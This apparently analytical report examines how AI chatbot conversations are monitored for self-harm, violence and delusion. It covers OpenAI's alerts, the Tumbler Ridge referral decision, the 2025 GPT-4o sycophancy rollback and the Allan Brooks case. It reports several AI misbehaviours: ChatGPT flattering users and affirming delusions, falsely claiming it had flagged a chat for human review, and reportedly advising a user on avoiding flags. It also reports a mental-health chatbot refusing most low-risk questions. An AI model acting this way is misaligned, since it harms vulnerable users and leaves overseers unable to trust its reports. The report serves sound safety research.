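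Psychiatric researchers have tried for years to predict suicide from medical records and surveys. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies, found sensitivities of 45–82% and specificities of 91–95%. The review also uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a tool flags people who go on to harm themselves than people who don't. Multiplying someone's odds of self-harm before the flag by this ratio gives their odds after it. A ratio of 10, about the best the review found, raises a risk of one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or 0.1%, which is the positive predictive value the review gives for populations where suicide and self-harm are rare. The same ratio raises a starting risk of about 2% to 17%.

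Earlier models for predicting suicidal acts also raised mostly false alarms. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* summarises a systematic review of models from five countries. Most classified people well overall, but for most models, no more than 1% of predictions of a suicidal act were correct.

A more detailed account history may not make a weak signal much stronger either. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* tested models that predict suicide attempts in the 90 days after a visit to a mental health clinic. When the most elaborate model flagged the 1% of visits with the highest scores, an attempt followed 11% of those visits, and the model caught 18% of all attempts. A simpler model with less information about timing did almost as well, at 10% and 16%. However, a chat log has far more entries than a medical record, so the result may not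 carry over.

Some researchers are more hopeful. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* reports an average positive predictive value of 41% across 46 studies, with a range from 2% to 100%. It covers suicidal thoughts as well as behaviour, and thoughts are much more common, so higher values are to be expected. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well on people outside the group used to build them, though only 8% had been tested that way. They also describe an argument for using such models, which is that clinics have to ration care somehow and currently do so by clinical judgement alone. But they rated every study that developed a model as being at high risk of bias. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using such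 tools to predict whether someone who has self-harmed will do so again, but Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that the institute's evidence review covered only two studies.

Chat logs could be more informative than medical records, because some people tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. NPR reported the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how much danger she was in. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT in which she had described that danger. Detecting what she had written would not have required predicting whether she would act, and a person who writes such things needs a good answer either way.

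### Matching the response to the error rate

How many false alarms are too many depends on what the alarm sets off. If responding to a true case does an amount of good B, and responding to a false one does an amount of harm C, the response is worthwhile when

B × positive predictive value > C × (1 − positive predictive value)

If 12% of alarms are true, there are about seven false alarms for each true one, so the benefit of helping one person in crisis has to outweigh the harm of seven mistakes. If 57% are true, there is less than one mistake to outweigh. A response that does little harm when mistaken can therefore be worthwhile even with a poor classifier, but an intrusive response can do more harm than good even with a fairly good one.

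| Response | Cost when the user is not in crisis |
|---|---|
| Gentler answer | An unwanted helpline number, or a plain question left unanswered |
| Safer model | A slower reply, perhaps in a different tone |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation, and staff lose time |
| Alert to a relative | A family is frightened, and a private matter comes out |

A company barely needs an alarm to give gentler answers, since it can train its model to answer everyone with care. OpenAI did this in October 2025 and tested the model on deliberately difficult conversations. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies to users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 93%. OpenAI cautions that the remaining errors aren't representative of ordinary traffic.

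Even this response has drawbacks if the model overuses it. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash and several general-purpose models 30 questions about suicide. When clinicians had rated a question as very low risk, the GPT-5 models answered directly every time, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. The researchers concede that Ash's low rate may reflect either sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. Not getting a direct answer would be unhelpful to a student who wants a statistic for an essay, but it wouldn't do them serious harm.

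Switching models by mistake does little more harm. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (September 2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which the company said apply its safety guidelines more consistently. A mistaken switch usually affects only the next few replies. Safety summaries can carry a mistake into later conversations, which may be why OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists how long the model should take earlier context into account.

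Alerts to relatives need much stronger evidence. The OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) lists possible harms of OpenAI's planned alerts, including privacy violations, distress from false notifications, and failures to alert when someone is in danger.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user name a friend or relative as a contact. The contact has to accept the role. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages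 them to check in, but does not quote the chat. OpenAI admits that a notification may not always match what the user is going through.

A false alarm does less harm under this design because the user has consented in advance and chosen the recipient, the message reveals little, and a person checks every alert. But ChatGPT warns the user before a reviewer reads the conversation, so a false alarm can unsettle the user even if the reviewer dismisses it minutes later. Some users may then stop confiding in the chatbot, which would also remove the signs of distress that the system looks for.

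The consent requirement reduces the workload too. If 1% of 800 million users had named a contact, the illustrative classifier with 99% specificity would produce about 91,000 flags a week among them, enough to occupy 190 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either few people have enrolled or the threshold is much stricter than the one used to produce the 0.15% figure.

A stricter threshold means more missed cases, and there is some evidence that cases are being missed among teenagers. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert after OpenAI's system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. In October 2026, the Indian Express article *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reported on tests that Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, ran with more than a dozen accounts. Alerts about suicide, self-harm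 or eating disorders often came late or never, and only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced any. OpenAI objected that linked accounts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. There were too few tests to estimate a miss rate, and Common Sense Media says parents still don't know how often the system fails to send an alert.

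## Tumbler Ridge: an account banned months before a shooting

Calling the police is the most intrusive response a company can make to a flag. In June 2025, OpenAI considered calling them about a flagged user and decided against it. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

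O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that an automated system had detected the ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. The chats described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), a group of staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the case fell short of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

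It is unclear how many OpenAI employees wanted to contact the Canadian authorities. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two of those who reviewed the account recommended it. In *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (CityNews, 2026), Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived being shot in the head and neck, says 12 did. Both figures could be right if more people joined the debate than read the chats.

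After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which confirmed this to The Canadian Press (2026). Once the killer's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which it also shared with the police.

### A violation found before the harm

OpenAI detected a breach of its usage policy almost eight months before the shooting. This was ordinary enforcement rather than pre-violation monitoring, and nothing published so far shows whether milder warning signs came earlier. The dispute is over the threshold for calling the police and the effect of the ban.

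A rule that requires harm to be imminent tends to discard the earliest detections, because the earlier a monitor detects a danger, the further off the harm is when staff read the file. In June 2025 the attack was months away, and Van Rootselaar may not yet have decided on it. A reviewer who concluded that she wasn't about to attack anyone would probably have been right.

The outcome may have depended on whether the threat was imminent. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province's complaint alleges the reviewers thought the risk was credible, but company leaders applied a "higher threshold" that also required the threat to be imminent. No court has tested that claim. Other plaintiffs allege that executives were protecting the company's image. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put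 image ahead of safety* (2026), saying that political and public relations factors played no part.

In a motion filed on 18 November, OpenAI's lawyers also said that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, which draws on Mother Jones. A referral at the time of the ban would have told the police who the person was and that they had expressed an interest in mass violence, but probably not where or when the attack would happen.

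According to the same motion, Van Rootselaar's use averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. The first average covers time before and after the ban, so it seems to combine both accounts. Adam Raine's use rose steeply in the months before he died, and a running count of flags would have risen with it. If Van Rootselaar's flags fell in proportion to her messages, a rule based on that count would have become less likely to raise an alarm in the three months before the attack.

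### What a ban ends

A ban takes a tool away from someone who has misused it, but it also stops the company from seeing what that person writes, unless it recognises them when they come back. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in the California cases, wrote that Van Rootselaar created the second account after OpenAI removed the first. In a log like the invented one at the start of this report, a new account has a new pseudonym and no earlier flags, so a reviewer would see its first flag as a first offence.

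The subject matter did not change much. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports repeated conversations between June 2025 and February 2026 about building and using firearms, along with talk of suicide and fantasies about mass shootings. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag. OpenAI hasn't said whether its classifiers flagged anything on the second account. Either the classifiers missed these conversations, or they flagged them and nobody connected the account with the person banned in June.

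OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, and O'Leary concedes that it failed to find this account. According to British Columbia's complaint, the company held a name, an email address, IP addresses and a rough location for both accounts. If the names or email addresses matched, a simple comparison would have linked the accounts. Tom's Hardware doesn't report whether they matched.

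Linking accounts requires a company to keep a banned user's identifying details, compare them with those of every new account, and decide how close a match has to be. A shared IP address is a weak match, because a family usually shares one and a school may put hundreds of pupils behind another. Location would narrow the search a good deal in a town of about 2,400 people, if the estimate is accurate to the town. But a mistaken link could lead the company to ban a brother or sister, or to attach someone else's violent history to them. Checking identity documents at sign-up would reduce such mistakes but would end anonymous use for everyone.

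A company could instead leave the account open with tighter limits and closer review. It could then keep monitoring the user, but it would also be serving someone it suspected of planning violence, which would be hard to defend if an attack followed. If it only bans the account, it can no longer monitor the user, and nobody else does so in its place. A referral avoids this choice because the police can investigate the person offline whether or not the chats continue.

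### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI sent its letter two days after Canadian ministers called in its safety team. Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that the ministers threatened to legislate if the company did not improve its protocols quickly. OpenAI promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of returning offenders, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its violence classifiers.

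It also described looser criteria for referral. Staff no longer need a user to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack before judging that violence may be imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. In April the company added that it assesses the most serious cases against structured criteria and that users can appeal bans. Its test for notifying the police still uses the words "imminent and credible".

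The letter says OpenAI began refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so some of the changes may have been in place before the shooting. If they were, the company could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, and might have referred this account in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review. Companies that loosen a threshold have good reason to review the cases that fell just short of the old one, since they already have the records and someone has read them.

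Outsiders can't check the claim that OpenAI would now refer the account. The company hasn't published its referral criteria in enough detail for others to apply them, and its own staff know that a shooting followed. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 file with several hundred old cases, give them all to reviewers who don't recognise the file, and count how many other people they would also report.

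Altman apologised in April for not notifying the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

### Inquiries and lawsuits

Several Canadian bodies are looking into the case, but their main findings are still to come. The province's chief coroner ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). In April, Solomon said Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's protocols. The RCMP's criminal investigation was still open in December.

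The province's privacy commissioner has had trouble getting documents from OpenAI. The commissioner's office first asked for the company's policies and details of its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar, then opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The investigation covers whether ChatGPT's responses could influence behaviour, which a review of the referral decision alone would miss.

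OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in federal court in California from victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. It has asked Judge Corley to dismiss them all, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn the police. OpenAI has also filed a motion to have the cases heard in British Columbia, which the judge is due to hear on 17 December.

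### A lower threshold

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. Officers could have considered a report from OpenAI alongside what they already knew, including whether there were guns in the house, while OpenAI's reviewers had only the text and the account details.

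The same history also gives reason to doubt that one more report would have led officers to act, because those earlier contacts did not prevent the attack. That question is for the inquest to examine.

A lower threshold would also send the police to people who were writing a thriller or venting about a boss. Mass shootings are so rare that nearly everyone reported under it would never have attacked anybody. A police visit can harm these people much more than an unwanted helpline number, because it can frighten their family and can go badly wrong if they are in a mental health crisis. Unlike users who name a trusted contact, they have not agreed to this in advance.

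Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. The company could then refer less alarming conversations for a second opinion without necessarily sending officers to more homes, but more strangers would read private chats. Giansante herself wants a legal duty to report, like those for banks and health professionals.

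Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, makes a related argument in court. California requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and Stacey says OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Therapy depends on candour too, so the state has evidently accepted that some patients will be less candid. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before reporting a threat, whereas OpenAI's reviewers start from a flagged transcript.

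Nobody seems to have measured how much less candid chatbot users become when they know they could be reported to the police. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The suit is evidence that some users object to having their conversations read, but it doesn't show that they write less as a result.

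If users did hold back, someone with violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them would lose a chance to be talked down, and the monitor would lose the messages it relies on. Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after her ban and reportedly went on discussing violence, so enforcement doesn't make everyone hold back, though a ban is much milder than a police visit.

OpenAI could check whether violent disclosures fell after it publicised its new criteria, but a drop might also mean that people had moved to another chatbot. Randomly varying how prominently the service explains its referral policy would give clearer evidence of how publicity affects disclosures, though it is hard to justify telling some users less than others about when their words might reach the police.

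### Referrals without a count

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments sent the company 620 requests for account data other than content, 146 requests for content, and 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026. Emergency requests were up from ten in the previous six months. The page doesn't say how many times OpenAI itself reported a violent threat to the police. It does list 126,597 child-safety reports that the company sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so publishing a total for outgoing reports is feasible.

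More of the chats may soon be public. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of instructions for making weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) describes the order as covering the lawsuits themselves, with versions free of most redactions due on 8 December. Those versions would contain the passages the plaintiffs chose to quote. The province counts more than 4,000 pages and 29,000 messages in the full history, and it isn't clear how much of it the public will see.

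Even the complete chats wouldn't cover other users' accounts. OpenAI hasn't said how many users it banned for violent content in June 2025, how many of those cases its staff debated, or how many of those users later hurt someone. Without those numbers, as with Adam Raine's flags, nobody can tell how many harmless people the police would have visited if OpenAI had used a lower threshold for reporting users.

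## GPT-4o and Allan Brooks: measuring flattery

Flattery appears in the chatbot's replies, whereas most of the warning signs in the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases were in what the user wrote. Flattery may also delight the user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable across the whole service. In May, ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of one Canadian user, Allan Brooks, for about three weeks.

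### The April update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

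OpenAI published its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and reported there that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The system violated the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, without any user having to break a rule.

The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping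 sycophancy in check.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Training favours whichever of two replies has the higher weighted total.

| | Main signal | User feedback | Total at 80/20 | Total at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher once user feedback carries more than about 29% of the weight. Several small changes could each pass testing separately but together exceed that threshold. OpenAI's two accounts don't give the real weights.

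### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI checked the update in three main ways before releasing it to everyone. It ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one. The results of both generally looked good. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

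OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Management therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few testers' unease. It went with the numbers, which OpenAI later described as the wrong call.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery. Thumbs ratings had helped to train the new model as well as to judge it, and a model that has learned to win approval should get good ratings whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is plausible for broken code or a wrong date, but a user who enjoys being told that a bad business plan is brilliant has no reason to give one. The same problem affects the approval ratings of risky conversations in Anthropic's study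 of 1.5 million conversations.

Even a mediocre classifier could have measured flattery directly. Suppose one catches 80% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, and an update doubles the true rate from 10% to 20%. The flagged share would rise from 17% to 24%. With 1,000 independent replies from each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries. Over half of the classifier's flags on the old version would be wrong, which makes it too crude to judge one user, but it could still detect the effect of an update because its error rates would be the same for both versions.

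### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers to try models before release, and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.

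These changes address the failures that OpenAI described. But the company didn't say what score on a sycophancy test would stop a launch, so an outsider can't check whether a later model passed. Almost everything known about the April decision comes from OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, cautions that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's two accounts of the sycophancy are more believable than most such publications because the company admits a serious mistake in them, although users had already noticed the flattery when they were published.

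### Three weeks in May

Brooks, a 47-year-old small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, dates the episode to 21 days in May. OpenAI had finished the rollback by then, so any GPT-4o replies Brooks received during those weeks came from the restored version, which OpenAI had described as more balanced. The rollback returned flattery to its earlier level, which was evidently still high enough to do harm.

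The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). If all of it fell within the 21 days, Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day. He broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Adler obtained the full transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report security vulnerabilities to the US National Security Agency.

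Adler then ran classifiers on ChatGPT's side of the conversation. OpenAI had built them for a study with the MIT Media Lab and published them for anyone to use. Two results attracted the most attention:

| What the classifier looks for in ChatGPT's message | Share of messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Unwavering agreement with the user | Over 85% |
| Affirmation of the user's uniqueness | Over 90% |

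Futurism reported both percentages. Zeff reported that the analysis used a sample of 200 messages. If Adler drew them at random, the margin of error on the 85% is about five percentage points, so sampling error matters little.

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI hadn't committed to using the classifiers when it released them. Adler also ran them months after the event, so his results don't show that OpenAI had such scores on file in May.

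### An escalation that never happened

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT said his distressed language had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had triggered another one manually. A few hours later, it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

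ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot cannot send a conversation to human reviewers and cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged one. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew how its systems worked, but ChatGPT was so insistent that he wondered whether the company had added the feature since he left.

An auditor could be misled in the same way, since a transcript in which the chatbot says it has escalated a conversation is not evidence that it did. The "action taken" field in a log is useful only if the software that performs the action writes the entry, and an auditor would have to check that entry against the reviewers' records.

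Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team to report severe psychological harm. After an exchange with an automated screener, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing its stored memories. When he asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team, he got a reply explaining that chatbots can make things up and suggesting that he give problematic answers a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but got no better response.

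OpenAI didn't need a classifier at this point, because the user had identified himself and described the harm. Better detection would have achieved little if the team receiving the flags had handled them like these emails. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

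### What the OpenAI and MIT classifiers ask

The classifiers come from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by Phang, Lampe and colleagues that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025, two months before Brooks's episode. Each classifier is a written question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure after reading part of a conversation. The original set has 25. Five cover whether a whole conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, or dependence. The other 20 cover narrower signs, and the software runs them only if the answer to a related broad question is yes.

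| Classifier | Whose message | Question, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer chatbot | User | Does the user prefer the chatbot to people for emotional discussions? |
| Distress from unavailability | User | Is the user upset when the chatbot is unavailable or unresponsive? |
| Seeking support | User | Is the user looking for emotional comfort? |
| Demands | ChatGPT | Does the message make needy or clingy demands on the user? |
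| Pet name | ChatGPT | Does the message call the user "honey", "sweetie" or similar? |
| Sentience | ChatGPT | Does the message claim that the chatbot is sentient? |

None of the 25 questions is about agreement or uniqueness. Adler's two labels probably come from an expanded set of 53 that OpenAI later built and also published. The first set might have missed much of Brooks's trouble, because a conversation about a mathematical breakthrough may not sound lonely or vulnerable. The software would have skipped the remaining questions unless the answer to at least one of the broad ones was yes.

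Phang and colleagues ran the original set on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They focused on users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, they added the 1,000 heaviest voice users to a group of "power users". They followed these users from then on and compared them with a random sample of other voice users.

Power users triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. But even among the roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the signs were concentrated in a small minority. The typical power user triggered most classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people in more than half of their conversations. An average over the whole service would hide the people most affected.

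The team also followed power users over time. For each user, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier and used its slope to measure change. The share stayed flat or fell for most users but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something in the person's life had caused the rise.

The software usually counted a conversation as positive if any message in it triggered the classifier, so false alarms added up in long conversations, as they do for heavy users. Phang and colleagues tested a correction. If a conversation has *N* scored messages, of which *m* triggered the classifier, and a standard conversation has *K* messages, then for conversations of at least standard length

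adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The result is the chance that a random sample of *K* messages contains at least one that triggered the classifier. With *K* set at 10, two such messages in a conversation of 20 give a score of 0.76, while two in a conversation of 100 give 0.19. Without the correction, both would score 1. When the researchers applied it to the trial data, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed much the same. Conversation length explains part of the link between heavy use and emotional signs, and apparently not most of it.

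### What the trial found about heavy use

The second half of the study was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use.

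By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised less. The study had no group that used no chatbot, so these changes can't be attributed to ChatGPT. Those who used it most socialised less and reported more dependence and more problematic use. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people.

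The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily, so the trial's findings on heavy use are as open to other explanations as the chat logs are. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, and some of them may already have been withdrawing. The researchers did assign participants to use voice or text. In real traffic, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, but trial participants using voice showed no clear excess of emotional signs. This suggests that people looking for emotional conversation choose voice.

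ChatGPT showed more emotional cues with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but users didn't clearly show more in return. This is mildly reassuring about a warm manner over a month of light use, but it is weak evidence about cases like Brooks's. Participants had to spend only 140 minutes with ChatGPT in total, compared with his 300 hours. Delusional episodes are also too rare for a trial of this size to measure. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 981 would include, on average, fewer than one such person in a given week.

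OpenAI's safety researchers drew a practical idea from the study, which was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. According to the New York Times report *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company did not return to the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The objection has some merit, but a break reminder does so little harm that weak evidence would have been enough to justify it.

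### How high is 85%?

Whether the classifiers would have singled Brooks out depends on how often they flag messages in ordinary conversations. If they flag 5% of ordinary messages for unwavering agreement, Brooks's rate of 85% was 17 times normal and should have set off an alarm. If they flag 40%, his rate was about twice normal. If they flag 80%, the same flags would appear in nearly everyone's chats and would be no reason to look at his.

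Agreement is also often appropriate. A student who solves an equation correctly should hear that the answer is right, and a classifier that can't tell whether a claim is true may record that reply as agreement too. Brooks's claims were false, but people determined that by checking the mathematics or the physics, and the 85% figure doesn't include their judgement.

The rates from the OpenAI and MIT study are the closest comparison, but they don't show whether 85% is unusual. Most power users rarely triggered most of the original classifiers, but those detect things like pet names and claims of sentience, which are surely rarer than agreement. Phang and colleagues ran the expanded set only on the trial's 31,857 conversations, and they counted conversations, whereas Adler counted messages, so the two sets of rates can't be compared directly.

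A better test would score individual messages in long, ordinary conversations with the same model, including some with people doing real mathematics. If the rate of unwavering agreement were much lower in those conversations than in Brooks's, that would support Adler's view that the tools could have identified him. A similar rate would mean that they couldn't have, and that ChatGPT was agreeing unwaveringly with almost everyone, as it did in April. In that case, OpenAI would have had a fault in the model to fix.

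Some signals, such as hours of use and message counts, require no judgement about content. Fourteen hours of use a day is unusual on any service. In *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, Wong mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes. Counting messages takes little computation, and a company knows the normal range for every account. A high count may also come from a programmer with a deadline, so it would work best as a reason to run the more compute-intensive classifiers.

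Those classifiers could also run during a conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes an evaluator that uses a general-purpose language model to look for signs of a one-sided emotional bond. It checks each user message and each reply in turn, several times, using all the dialogue before it. The paper is a feasibility study, so its results don't establish what the error rates would be on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

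### Transcripts from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) has since examined more conversations like Brooks's. The team collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots say. A language model read each message with the three before it and scored, from 0 to 10, how well each code fitted. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the most sensitive ones required a 9.

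Most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The paper gives the share as over 80% in one place and over 70% in another, perhaps because one figure pools all messages and the other averages across participants. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages.

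These shares resemble Adler's, but they have the same weakness. Everyone in the study had suffered a delusional episode, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They say their codes aren't meant to be unique to delusional conversations. One of the six sycophancy codes matched 36.3% of chatbot messages. It covers replies that restate what the user has said to show understanding, which good therapists and helpdesk staff also do routinely.

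Comparisons within the logs are more informative, because the same people's other messages provide a baseline. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who already plan to chat for a long time may turn to romance, and the logs aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. A monitor could use the pattern in either case, provided it also holds among users who come to no harm.

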